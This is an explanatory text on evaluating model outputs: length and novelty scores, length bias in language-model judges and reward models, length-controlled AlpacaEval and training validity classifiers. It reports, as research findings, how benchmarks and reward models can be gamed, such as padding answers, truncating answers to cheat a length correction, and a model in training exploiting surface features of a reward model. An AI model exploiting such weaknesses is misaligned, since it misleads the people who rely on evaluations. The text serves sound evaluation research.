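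Token novelty is also a problem when people wrote all the text. Syed and colleagues measured the share of words in human-written conclusions that did not occur in the argument. It averaged 33.2% on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users defend an opinion, and 81.6% on debate sites. They attributed the high figure to debate sites attaching many separate arguments to one conclusion. Input length must matter too, since the forum posts averaged 312 words and the debate arguments 44.5. The source of the text can therefore produce a gap of almost 50 points even when the conclusions are equally informative.

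### Real answers and shuffled answers

Even without human ratings, researchers can check whether a score depends on the question at all. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11,528 open-ended questions from the forum AskReddit. Five open models of 7 to 10 billion parameters answered each question in under 50 words. The researchers scored each answer against the human replies to its question, then shuffled the answers so that each was paired with the replies to a different question, and scored them again.

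A good metric should score real pairs higher than shuffled ones and separate better models from worse ones. The paper calls the first property the metric's "validity", which is different from the validity of an output. It measures both properties with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 is a large one.

No metric was good at both separating real pairs from shuffled ones and ranking the models. Cosine similarity, which compares the embeddings of two texts, averaged about 29% for real pairs and 5% for shuffled ones (a d of about 2). But all five models scored between 28.6% and 29.2%, so it could not rank them. BERTScore precision, which matches each token of an answer to the most similar token in a reply, separated real from shuffled pairs less well (a d of about 0.8) but seemed to rank the models, with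 a d of up to 0.63.

That ranking mostly reflected answer length. The models ranked almost exactly in order of their average word count, from Qwen2.5 at 12 words to Llama 3.1 at 33. To remove this effect, Krishnappa and colleagues fitted a single straight line predicting score from word count across all the models' answers, then compared how far each model's scores fell above or below it. The largest difference between models fell from 0.63 to 0.09. On another metric, MoverScore, it fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so length did not explain every gap between models.

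The study also recorded the ratio of each answer's length to that of the replies. This ratio barely differed between real and shuffled pairs, as expected of a measure that ignores content.

Krishnappa and colleagues did not test token novelty, but their overlap results suggest how it would behave. On ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, real answers scored 22% to 25% against their best-matching reply, while shuffled answers scored about 15%. A score that rewards words absent from the replies would therefore tend to favour the shuffled answers. Token novelty instead compares an output with the question, and since these questions are short, the difference between real and shuffled answers would probably be smaller.

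Length affected relevance ratings in the opposite direction. Three language models rated the relevance of each answer, giving shuffled answers an average of 1.2 out of 5 and real answers averages between 4.1 and 4.6. The ratings also separated the five models moderately, and models with longer answers tended to score higher.

The study has no human ratings, so it cannot show which of the five models was best, and they may have been close in quality. A length score also fails the minimal test of telling real answers from shuffled ones. Passing that test would not show that a score measures quality, because an on-topic answer can still be bad.

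### Where counting words works

Simple counts can agree with people very well in a narrow task. He, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *HAUSER*, evaluated similes that a model inserts into a plain sentence, turning "They gleamed" into, say, "They gleamed like the eyes of an angry cat". The thing the subject resembles, here the eyes, is the simile's *vehicle*. Their informativeness score is the number of words in the vehicle, averaged when a sentence has $m$ of them:

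$$I=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{v}\text{len}(v).$$

Three people rated the informativeness of each simile from 1 to 5. Word count had a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with their ratings and a rank correlation of 0.88. The Pearson correlation was nearly as high as that between raters, since each rater's scores had an average correlation of 0.85 with the mean of the other two raters' scores.

A simple novelty score also tracked human judgement fairly well. To measure creativity, He and colleagues counted how often a simile's vehicle appears in a database of millions of similes and took the negative logarithm, so that rare vehicles score high. The score had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, while the best existing diversity metric reached 0.32. The raters' agreement with each other was about 0.55, which leaves little room for any score to do better.

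How far these results extend depends on whether the similes were already relevant. All 150 came from one model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task, with up to five for each of 44 sentences. The researchers had removed similes that raters couldn't judge without more context and those that some raters thought good and others bad. The set therefore contained no irrelevant text, such as a sentence about shipping invoices, but it did include similes that raters agreed were bad.

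For a sentence in which a man is struck from behind and sinks, raters gave the simile "like a stone" 4.7 for quality and 2.0 for informativeness, but gave "like an empty sack" 1.3 and 3.0. An empty sack doesn't sink like a man, but the phrase contains more detail, and raters scored informativeness only by how rich the vehicle was. Across the whole set, word count had almost no correlation (−0.04) with the study's automatic measure of quality, though that measure was only a rough guide to what people thought.

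The correlation of 0.8 supports using length to measure how much a phrase contains when all the phrases come from one model that is attempting the task and has no incentive to pad. It doesn't show that length measures informativeness in the fuller sense of new and relevant content. The raters also gave the empty sack 3.7 for creativity, two points more than the stone, whereas the fiction writers almost never called a phrase novel if it didn't fit. The way researchers ask for a rating of newness affects whether that rating already includes validity.

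A metric that correlates highly with human judgement on one task also tends to correlate less well on others. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence for many automatic metrics and found that their agreement with people varied by task and dataset. For example, one study of news summaries found ROUGE-1 the weakest of the ROUGE metrics, while another, on different data, found it the strongest.

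### Longer conclusions, fewer valid ones

Length is a worse guide when the systems being compared work in different ways. Syed and colleagues tested several models fine-tuned to write an argument's conclusion, along with Arg-PageRank, which picks the sentence most central to the argument and lightly paraphrases it. The fine-tuned models' outputs averaged 12 words, and Arg-PageRank's averaged 24. Two expert writers judged whether each output was a conclusion and, if so, whether it was specific enough to be informative. The table gives the share of outputs that both writers judged to be informative conclusions, for Arg-PageRank and the plain fine-tuned model, on 100 arguments from each source.

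| Source of the argument | Fine-tuned: valid conclusion | Fine-tuned: informative | Arg-PageRank: valid conclusion | Arg-PageRank: informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView posts | 36% | 4% | 11% | 7% |
| Debate sites | 14% | 6% | 10% | 6% |
| ChangeMyView comments | 12% | 2% | 17% | 9% |

A length score would favor Arg-PageRank by about two to one everywhere. On the posts, choosing it would slightly raise the number of informative conclusions but cut the number of valid ones by more than two thirds. On the comments, it would be the right choice for both validity and informativeness. The researchers found that every system struggled with comments, partly because comments refer back to the original post and often agree with only half of it.

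At least 90% of Arg-PageRank's invalid outputs were sentences that did not argue for anything, while the fine-tuned model more often produced a claim about the wrong subject. When Arg-PageRank did pick a real conclusion, it was usually an informative one. On posts, roughly 7 in 11 were informative, compared with 4 in 36 for the fine-tuned model. These numbers are small, but they fit the trade-off Syed and colleagues describe, in which a concise conclusion leaves out the specifics that a reader without much background would want.

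The other system would probably score higher on token novelty, since a lightly paraphrased sentence from the argument adds few new words. Length and novelty, the two simple measures of informativeness, would then disagree, and neither could show which outputs were conclusions.

### Length in people's and models' preferences

People often prefer longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Singhal and colleagues showing that longer responses are over-represented among the ones people choose in preference datasets. Developers use these datasets to train reward models, which score a language model's outputs during its training, and a reward model can learn from them to treat length as a sign of quality.

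Language models used as judges have similar tendencies. *BiasScope* (2026) defines their length bias as a preference for longer or shorter outputs regardless of quality and relevance. A longer answer often contains more of what the reader wanted, and preferring it for that reason is not length bias under this definition.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that a GPT-4 judge did not reward length as such. They had GPT-4 answer the same instructions under different prompts, and the judge compared each version with the normal answer. Detailed answers beat normal ones, and normal ones beat concise ones. But the normal answer beat both long answers prompted to include broad, unrelated detail and its own text pasted three times in a row.

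Hu and colleagues explain this by treating the quality of an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ as the sum of two parts:

$$Q(z\mid x)\propto D(z\mid x)+H(z\mid x).$$

Here $D$ is *desirability*, the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It does not depend on length and is close to validity. $H$ is *information mass*, measured by conditional entropy, and it grows with length. Entropy, like surprisal, can be high for irrelevant text, so this model relies on $D$ alone to detect irrelevance.

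The experiment does not show how much irrelevant padding an answer can contain before a judge marks it down. To isolate desirability, the researchers kept the entropy of the undesirable answers close to that of the normal ones, so they did not test unrelated material that adds a great deal of entropy. If quality really is a sum, a large enough entropy $H$ could make up for a low desirability $D$. They did show that a simple prompt could exploit the judge's preference for information. Asking GPT-4 for richly detailed, relevant and logical answers raised its win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 70%.

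### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

AlpacaEval was a popular automatic benchmark for chatbots in 2023 and 2024. A model answered 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 judge compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also a version of GPT-4. The score was the average probability that the judge preferred the tested model. Its designers did not control for length because they found that people had a similar bias towards longer answers on the same data. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their models' rankings by making them wordier.

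Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would have been if the two models' answers had been equally long. They describe the judge's preference with a logistic regression. For the tested model $m$, the baseline $b$ and their answers $z_m$ and $z_b$ to instruction $x$, the probability that $m$ wins is

$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\!\frac{|z_m|-|z_b|}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

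The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The first two terms represent the models' general quality. The third represents the effect of length. In it, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and tanh flattens out, so going from long to very long makes little difference. The last term accounts for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline.

The calculation goes as follows.

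1. Collect the judge's preferences for every model on the leaderboard.
2. Fit one regression across all the models to estimate the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction.
3. Keep those difficulties fixed and fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so that adding a new model leaves the old scores unchanged.
4. Set the length term to zero, compute the win probability for each instruction again, and take the average.

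Suppose that for one instruction the quality and difficulty terms add up to −0.4, $\phi$ is 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Without the length term, the predicted win probability is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%. The length term adds tanh(1), or 0.76, which raises the probability to $\sigma(0.36)$, or 59%, so the model is predicted to win only because its answer is longer.

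The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. After length control, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. For Claude 2.1, the spread shrank less, from about 15 points to 12. Some of the remaining spread may reflect real differences in quality, because a very concise answer can leave out things the user needed.

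Length control also raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between answers from two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The increase falls just short of conventional significance (p = 0.07), and the site's users may themselves prefer long answers.

The researchers also found that the new score can be cheated by cutting nearly all of a model's answers down to a few characters and leaving intact only the good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributes the losses to short length and predicts a much better result at equal length. When GPT-4's answers were altered this way, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled one was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

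Simpler corrections worked less well overall. Averaging the win rate separately over longer and shorter answers gave a correlation of 0.95 with Chatbot Arena and was far easier to cheat by shortening answers. Dividing the win rate by a function of length gave a correlation of 0.96 and was harder to cheat than the regression, but asking models for longer answers changed their scores more. Hu and colleagues' version of the benchmark compares each answer with a baseline answer from the same range of lengths instead of applying a correction formula.

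### Length bias since 2024

Later studies have found that length bias persists and that removing it sometimes has drawbacks. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between reward and length in reward models whose training was meant to eliminate the bias. The paper's own correction left two of these correlations almost unchanged and raised a third from 0.37 to 0.44. A positive correlation isn't necessarily an error, though, since the longer answers may have been better.

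*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a measure that deals with this objection, for judges that rate answers about images. It splits the test pairs by whether the better answer is the longer or the shorter one, and subtracts the judge's accuracy on one group from its accuracy on the other:

$$LB=\text{Acc}_{\text{longer is better}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{shorter is better}}.$$

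A judge that is right 80% of the time in the first group and 55% in the second has a length bias of 25 points. A judge that is equally accurate in both groups has a length bias of zero, even if most of the better answers are long.

The same paper applies this idea to informativeness, because judges often chose the fuller answer even when the image showed it to be wrong. On one benchmark, the fuller answer was wrong in 32% of the pairs, and the judges were more than 65% accurate. When the researchers balanced the pairs so that the fuller answer was wrong half the time, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. Judges can therefore appear to agree fairly well with people just because the test contains few pairs in which the fuller answer is wrong. The same imbalance would raise a word count's agreement with people. The simile data, which all came from a model trained for the task, probably contained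 few such cases.

Removing the effect of length can also remove useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues (2025) on two methods, one that balances the training data by length and one that separates length from quality inside the reward model. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they also reduced overall agreement with human preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer response.

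*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several surface features at once, so after one is corrected, such as length, a model in training can still exploit the others. Formatting may be one of these features. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured style bias of 0.10 to 0.76 in language-model judges before any correction, and warns that this could disadvantage models that use less markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and lists.

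### Why removing length does not test relevance

A length correction changes a score by an amount that depends only on how long the output is. Let $s(x,y)$ be any score for output $y$ given input $x$, and subtract an adjustment for length:

$$\tilde s(x,y)=s(x,y)-b\,|y|.$$

Now attach the same output to a different input $x'$, as in the shuffling test. The adjustment is the same both times, so it cancels:

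$$\tilde s(x,y)-\tilde s(x',y)=s(x,y)-s(x',y).$$

The corrected score therefore responds to relevance exactly as much as the original did. Corpus novelty does not use the input, so an output scores the same with its real input as with an unrelated one, both before and after correction. Token novelty is often lower with the real input, because the output usually shares more words with it. A capable language-model judge would score the real pair much higher, but the correction would not be the cause. Length-controlled AlpacaEval makes the same kind of adjustment, but does so before converting the result to a probability. Its correlation of 0.98 depends on a judge that already reads the instruction.

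In the fire example, a straight line fitted to the four candidates gives the expected number of new words at each length. Subtracting this from a candidate's actual number of new words gives a novelty score corrected for length.

| Candidate | New words | Expected for its length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| lighting a fire | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| at a BBQ | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| in a field of dry grass | 5 | 5.4 | −0.4 |
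| while the committee reviewed quarterly shipping invoices | 7 | 6.7 | +0.3 |

The correction helps somewhat, since the BBQ now ranks first. But the committee still scores higher than the field of dry grass, whose score has dropped almost to the level of the paraphrase. The committee's advantage came from sharing no words with the input as well as from its length.

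## How to label data and train a validity classifier

Unlike a length correction, a validity classifier can learn from human labels whether an output fits its input. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) used one to screen commonsense statements generated by GPT-3. Each statement joins an event to an inference, such as "X starts running, so X gets in shape". GPT-3 produced 6.5 million statements, too many to check by hand, and human raters accepted 78.5% of a sample. The researchers had people label 10,000 statements, then trained the classifier, which they called a "critic", to screen the rest.

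### Writing the labelling rule

West and colleagues asked raters how often each statement holds true. Raters chose from "always/often", "sometimes/likely", "farfetched/never", "invalid" (for statements that make no sense) and "too unfamiliar to judge". A statement counted as accepted if it received either of the first two answers. The instructions told raters to forgive spelling mistakes and not to worry about how many of each answer they gave. Separate tick boxes let raters mark a statement as outdated or offensive without having to call it false.

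For training, the researchers reduced the five answers to two, accepted and not accepted, so a statement that the rater did not know enough to judge got the same label as nonsense. This probably did little harm here, because only 2.8% of the statements in their evaluation ended up without a judgement. In a specialist subject, the same choice could teach a classifier to reject obscure statements.

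A classifier finds only the faults that its labelling rule covers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a classifier trained to rate the educational value of web pages, one of the filters developers use to select training text for language models. It scored deliberately defective text higher than ordinary web text, probably because most of the defective text imitates technical documentation. In the fire example, raters asked only whether a phrase makes sense would accept the committee and its shipping invoices. They also need to see the action and judge whether the circumstance changes how acceptable that action is.

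### Choosing outputs and collecting ratings

West and colleagues drew their 10,000 statements at random from GPT-3's output. A random sample contains each kind of mistake about as often as the model makes it, and its labels give a direct estimate of the human validity rate. The drawback is that it contains few examples of rare mistakes. If one output in 500 is irrelevant, a training set of 8,000 contains only about 16 irrelevant examples.

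The sample should come from the models the classifier will judge, since models make different kinds of errors at different rates. In a smaller experiment, West and colleagues labelled 2,000 statements from each of four sources and trained a separate critic for each. Before filtering, raters accepted 65% of the statements from the language model T5-11B, 72% from GPT-J, 79% from GPT-3 and 84% of the human-written statements.

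The researchers collected one rating for each training statement but three for each statement in their main evaluation. This is a sensible use of a limited budget. Occasional wrong labels do limited damage in training because raters' individual mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but in a test set they cap the measurable accuracy. If a single rater agrees with the majority 90% of the time, a classifier that always matched the majority would score only 90% against single ratings.

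Labelling on this scale was fairly cheap. Raters earned 17 cents per page, so 10,000 labels cost at most $1,700 in pay, and less if each page held more than one statement.

### Deciding what to do with disagreement

When several people rate the same output, the researcher needs a rule for combining their ratings into one label, and the measured validity rate depends on that rule as well as on the outputs. Suppose that each rater independently has a 20% chance of rejecting a particular output. A majority vote of three raters rejects it about 10% of the time, while a rule that requires only one rejection from two raters rejects it 36% of the time.

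*Localized Symbolic Knowledge Distillation for Visual Commonsense Models* (Park, Hessel and colleagues, 2023) used a strict rule of this kind for a critic that judges statements about images. Two people rated each statement on two criteria, and a single "reject" was enough to reject it. Only 45% of statements passed. With 20,000 training examples, the critic reached an F1 score of 66 out of 100 (F1 is high only if precision and recall both are). Keeping the highest-scoring fifth of the statements raised the share of acceptable ones from 45% to 70%, but discarded about two thirds of the acceptable statements.

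Collapsing the ratings into one label loses information about near misses. Park and colleagues therefore trained the critic to predict the average ratings as well as the final label, which raised its F1 score from 64.3 to 66.0.

Borderline cases need a decision too. In the 2022 shared task on the validity and novelty of conclusions, three annotators answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to each question. Between 1% and 4% of items ended without a clear answer. The organisers, Heinisch and colleagues, left these items out of the test set but kept them in the training data, where researchers handled them in at least three ways:

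- The organisers' own baseline system ignored the unclear labels.
- van der Meer, Reuver and colleagues (2022), in *Will It Blend?*, counted them as "not valid" or "not novel", without measuring what difference this made.
- Heinisch, Plenz and colleagues (2022), in *Data Augmentation for Improving the Prediction of Validity and Novelty*, treated an unclear validity label as unknown and an unclear novelty label as one half.

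Dropping unclear items from a test makes the test easier than real use, in which borderline outputs arrive along with all the others.

### Splitting the data

Researchers divide the labelled examples into three sets. They train the classifier on the training set and choose its settings and threshold using the development set. They then use the test set to measure how well the finished classifier works on examples not used to build it. West and colleagues randomly split their 10,000 statements into 8,000 for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing.

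A random split is safe only if the training and test examples have little in common. GPT-3 wrote roughly 39 statements for each event, but the labelled sample was such a small part of the total that a test statement had only about a 5% chance of sharing its event with any training statement. In the shared task, each premise came with five to ten conclusions, some of which differed only slightly in wording. A random split would have put near-copies in both sets, so the organisers used entirely different debate topics for training and testing.

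The test set shared eight topics with the development set and added seven new ones. On average, 7.2 of the 14 systems correctly answered items on the shared topics, compared with 5.3 for items on the new topics. Some of this gap may be because the new topics were harder. One was the withdrawal from Iraq, which the organisers considered unusually hard because it requires knowledge of US foreign policy.

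### Fine-tuning the model

West and colleagues started from RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model used mainly to classify text. They found that it worked best if it was first trained on MNLI, a large inference dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. This trains the model to compare two texts before it is trained on validity labels. Van der Meer and colleagues got a similar result with arguments. Their model first trained on inference scored 65 for validity, while one first trained to recognise how arguments relate to each other scored 57, although the two also differed in another training step.

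The researchers then added a small network on top of the model to turn its reading of a statement into a probability $p$ that a human would accept it. Classifiers of this kind normally learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss over the $N$ training examples:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[z_i\log p_i+(1-z_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big].$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the rater accepted example $i$ and 0 otherwise. Confident mistakes add the most to the sum. For a rejected statement, a predicted probability of 0.6 adds 0.9, and a predicted probability of 0.9 adds 2.3.

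West and colleagues replaced the placeholders X and Y with random names, tried a small range of settings, and stopped training when results on the development set no longer improved. For comparison, they also filtered the statements by the probability GPT-3 assigned to them, which needs no labels. The trained critic did better at every level of precision and recall.

#### Labels or preferences

Developers often train reward models on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, which leaves the overall level of the scores for each prompt undetermined. Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and add any amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt:

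$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x).$$

The result of comparing two answers to the same prompt doesn't change. But with a fixed pass mark, a large $c(x)$ could make every answer to one prompt pass, and a small one could make every answer to another prompt fail.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained otherwise identical reward models with and without information about the average human rating of each prompt's answers. They then kept the 30% of answers that each model scored highest across all prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, the model without this information was slightly better at comparing answers to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%), but people had rated its top-scoring answers 0.12 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. A validity classifier applies one threshold to every input, so it should learn from accept-or-reject labels, either alone or alongside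 preferences.

### Setting the threshold

West and colleagues tried several thresholds and evaluated each with new human ratings, taking the majority vote of three people on each statement in a sample of 3,000. At least 1,000 of these statements remained after the strictest filtering, so the sampling error at that threshold is about one percentage point.

| Statements kept | Human acceptance | Share of acceptable statements kept | Share that are distinct |
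|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million (all) | 78.5% | 100% | 68% |
| 5.1 million | 88.4% | 88% | 72% |
| 4.4 million | 91.5% | 79% | 74% |
| 3.0 million | 95.3% | 56% | 78% |
| 2.5 million | 96.4% | 47% | 80% |

The third column is an estimate from the first two. For comparison, people accepted 86.8% of the statements in an existing human-written collection of about 600,000, so even the mildest filter produced a larger and slightly more accurate collection.

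Each further gain in precision meant discarding more acceptable statements for every bad one. The first cut removed 1.4 million statements, of which roughly 40% were acceptable. The last cut, from 3.0 to 2.5 million, removed about nine acceptable statements for every bad one. West and colleagues could accept this loss because they wanted clean training data and had plenty of statements to choose from. A smaller language model that they trained on the strictest selection produced acceptable inferences 87.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for one trained on everything. The same threshold would mislead someone evaluating a model, because it would reject more than half of the model's acceptable outputs.

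The rise in the share of distinct statements surprised the researchers, who had worried that the critic would keep only safe and similar ones. They suggested that GPT-3 falls back on common sentence patterns when it writes something inconsistent. But by their measure, even removing inferences at random would raise the share. They counted a statement as distinct if it shared little wording with the other inferences for the same event and relation, so removing some of those inferences also removes potential duplicates. For example, if ten inferences form five pairs of near-copies, only half are distinct. If four of the ten survive at random, about 83% of the survivors will be distinct on average. The total number of distinct statements still fell, from 4.4 million to 2.0 million.

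Thresholds also don't transfer well to other data. For each of six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of a dataset. These thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but on a second dataset from the same series, five of the six kept 46% to 60%. Anyone who reuses a published threshold should therefore check it on newly labelled outputs from their own task.

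### Checking for shortcuts

A classifier can do well on a test without comparing the output with the input, because some statements are bad due to one half alone. For example, GPT-3 generated the event "PersonX has a fire in the bath", which makes any inference attached to it bad. Other statements have halves that are fine separately but wrong together, such as "X cannot find his shirt, as a result X is wearing a shirt".

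West and colleagues compared their critic with versions that saw only part of each statement, to find out which kind of mistake it was catching. They measured average precision, which is calculated by ranking the test statements by score, finding the share that are acceptable from the top of the ranking down to each acceptable statement, and averaging those shares. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the overall share of acceptable statements.

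| What the critic used | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random ranking) | 79.3 |
| The inference alone | 81.9 |
| The event alone | 86.2 |
| Both, without any interaction between them | 87.1 |
| Both together | 94.0 |

The fourth row shows an approximation of the full critic that adds one score for the event and one for the inference. It achieves slightly more than half of the full critic's improvement over chance. The remaining 6.9 points come from considering the event and inference together.

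Those 6.9 points are essential for detecting irrelevance. Suppose a score is the sum of a part $f$ that depends only on the input and a part $g$ that depends only on the output. Take two inputs with their own outputs, and then swap the outputs. The total is the same before and after:

$$\begin{aligned}&\big[f(x_1)+g(y_1)\big]+\big[f(x_2)+g(y_2)\big]\\&\quad=\big[f(x_1)+g(y_2)\big]+\big[f(x_2)+g(y_1)\big].\end{aligned}$$

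Such a score gives real pairs and swapped pairs the same average, however well it performs on a test full of badly phrased statements.

The event-only result points to another problem, which affects comparisons between models. GPT-3 wrote the events as well as the inferences, so penalising a bad event made sense. But when a researcher gives several models the same fixed inputs, the input can't show which model answered better. A classifier that relies on it would reject every model's answers to certain inputs.

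#### Newer versions of the check

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed parts of the input to reward models that score solutions to maths problems. Deleting the question changed the scores less than deleting parts of the solution, and made little difference to how well the models selected correct solutions. Qwen2.5-Math, the model that generated the solutions, averaged 64.4% correct on four sets of problems. Using one of the reward models to select the best of 16 solutions raised the average to 66.5% with the question in the input and 66.1% without it.

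Those reward models may still reject a solution to the wrong problem. All 16 candidates were attempts at the same question, so they did not differ in relevance. The reward model's scores changed more when Xu and colleagues replaced the question with a different one than when they removed it, and changed most when they altered the numbers in the question.

In a similar test across different prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one generic instruction, such as "Please respond." With the real prompts, a reward model's average score for each prompt correlated with the average human rating at between 0.40 and 0.58. With the generic instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, so the prompt did matter for comparisons between prompts.

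They also scored each answer under the wrong prompt, which is the most direct check for irrelevance. But the reward model that penalised wrong prompts most heavily was not the best at selecting helpful answers. As with the shuffled AskReddit answers, passing this test is necessary but not enough.

### The 2022 shared task

Several teams in the shared task used the same labelled data, with 750 conclusions for training, 202 for development and 520 for testing. Systems had to predict whether each conclusion was valid and whether it was novel, which gives four possible classes. The main score was the average F1 over the four classes, so a rare class counted as much as a common one. The table shows selected results, including separate scores for validity and novelty.

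| System | Both | Validity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-3 for validity, fine-tuned RoBERTa for novelty | 45.2 | 74.6 | 61.8 |
| Classifier using a commonsense knowledge base | 43.1 | 59.2 | 70.0 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa for both | 38.7 | 65.0 | 61.8 |
| Prompted GPT-3 for both | 35.3 | 74.6 | 46.1 |
| Organisers' baseline (simple fine-tuned RoBERTa) | 23.9 | 60.0 | 36.1 |

The winning entry, by van der Meer and colleagues, combined two models because neither was good at predicting both validity and novelty. The organisers calculated that combining the best validity predictions from one team with the best novelty predictions from another would have scored 53.3.

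Van der Meer and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa did worse on invalid conclusions, which a validity filter most needs to identify, than on valid ones. Its F1 on invalid conclusions was 50, compared with 62 for GPT-3. On valid conclusions it scored 80, slightly better than GPT-3's 78.

Novelty was harder than validity for most systems, and adding background knowledge helped. Plenz, Opitz and colleagues later linked each premise to its conclusion through chains of facts from a knowledge base (*Similarity-weighted Construction of Contextualized Commonsense Knowledge Graphs for Knowledge-intense Argumentation Tasks*, 2023). A simple classifier using features of these chains and some features of the text scored 43.9 overall, with 70.7 for validity and 63.3 for novelty. Without the chains, the overall score dropped by almost 12 points.

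Judging novelty is also difficult in other settings. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) had language models rate the novelty of research ideas on a five-category scale, and the best average F1 was 17.2. The ratings were typically about one category off, and no model correctly identified an idea in the lowest category. Novelty here means difference from earlier research rather than from a premise.

#### The missing class

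Only 18 of the 750 training conclusions (about 2%) were novel but not valid, compared with 96 of the 520 test conclusions (18%). A system could misclassify every conclusion of this kind with little effect on its training accuracy, then get nearly a fifth of the test set wrong. The organisers found that many of these conclusions were hard for the systems to recognise.

The task's rule counts plainly irrelevant text as neither valid nor novel, so this class does not contain it. The training set had plenty of examples that were neither valid nor novel, and every system found off-topic conclusions easy to detect. A classifier had to learn from the 18 examples how to reject new content that stays on the subject but does not follow from the premise. For the news about the bridge, an example would be "The mayor closed the bridge to punish the shopkeepers". Token novelty rewards both that sentence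 and the one about penguins, but a classifier trained on this data would probably reject only the one about penguins.

### Where to get negative examples

If the labelled sample contains too few examples of a certain kind of failure, researchers can produce more. Three sources are common, and the classifier learns something different from each. The examples below again use the input "The only bridge into the town closed for repairs this morning".

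| Source | Example | What it teaches | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid output from another input | Caffeine improves physical performance. | The output must fit this input | Too easy, and sometimes still valid |
| A labelled mistake by a model | The town closed for repairs this morning. | The mistakes that this model makes | Rare kinds of mistake are missing |
| An edited version of a valid output | Deliveries to the shops will not run late. | Small changes can reverse the meaning | The edit leaves a recognisable pattern |

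#### Random pairing

Pairing inputs with the wrong outputs produces examples of irrelevant text without extra annotation. It can also remove the shortcuts described above. If each input and each output appears in one matched pair and one mismatched pair, neither alone reveals the label.

But the input and output in a random pair are so different that a classifier can reject the pair by topic alone. If it sees no other negatives, it could learn to accept anything about bridges, including the mayor's revenge. Pairing each output with an input similar to its original one makes the task harder. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested several kinds of wrong prompt: random prompts, the nearest prompts by wording or meaning, random prompts of about the same length, and related tasks. Someone building a training set can use the same kinds.

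The more similar the inputs are, the more often a pair labeled invalid is actually valid. For example, "at a BBQ" changes how acceptable it is to set a fire, but also how acceptable it is to eat with your fingers. People should therefore check a sample of the pairs before anyone trains on them.

#### Model errors

All the negatives in West and colleagues' training set were GPT-3's mistakes. Rao and colleagues likewise trained their classifier for moral circumstances on human-labelled model outputs. Such negatives are the most realistic because they resemble the outputs the classifier will have to assess. They also take the most labelling, since people have to label many good outputs to find them. With 78.5% of GPT-3's outputs acceptable, 8,000 labels yield about 1,700 negatives of all kinds combined.

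Some recent projects first filter the examples so that acceptable and unacceptable ones differ in only one respect. *Minerva* (2026) describes a small classifier that judges the quality of a model's reasoning about cybersecurity threats. Its training data included only responses with a correct final answer, and a language model labelled their reasoning as good or bad. The classifier therefore could not succeed just by recognising correct answers, but it would learn any systematic errors in the language model's labels.

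*Right in the Right Way* (2026) applies the same idea to a classifier that distinguishes a model's answers from human ones. The task differs from judging validity, but the training problem is similar. The researchers kept the two classes equal in size and used only model answers that had passed a correctness check, so that the classifier wouldn't learn to spot obvious errors instead. In validity data, length is an obvious variable to hold constant across the classes. If the invalid examples are mostly short, the classifier may learn to reward length, which is one of the faults it is meant to correct.

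#### Edited examples

Heinisch, Plenz and colleagues filled the gaps in the shared task's training data by automatically editing examples. They created novel but invalid conclusions by adding or removing the word "not" in conclusions that were both novel and valid. They created valid but not novel conclusions by replacing the original with a summary of the premise. To create an example whose conclusion was neither valid nor novel, they could add the negated conclusion to the premise, so that the original conclusion contradicted the premise.

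Balancing the classes in this way, while keeping the total at 750 training examples, raised the overall score from 23.2 to 38.3. Nearly all of the improvement was in novelty, where the score rose from 36.1 to 66.2. Before the change, the model had not correctly identified any novel conclusions. The validity score fell slightly, from 61.5 to 57.2, so the edits helped with the task as a whole but didn't produce a better validity classifier.

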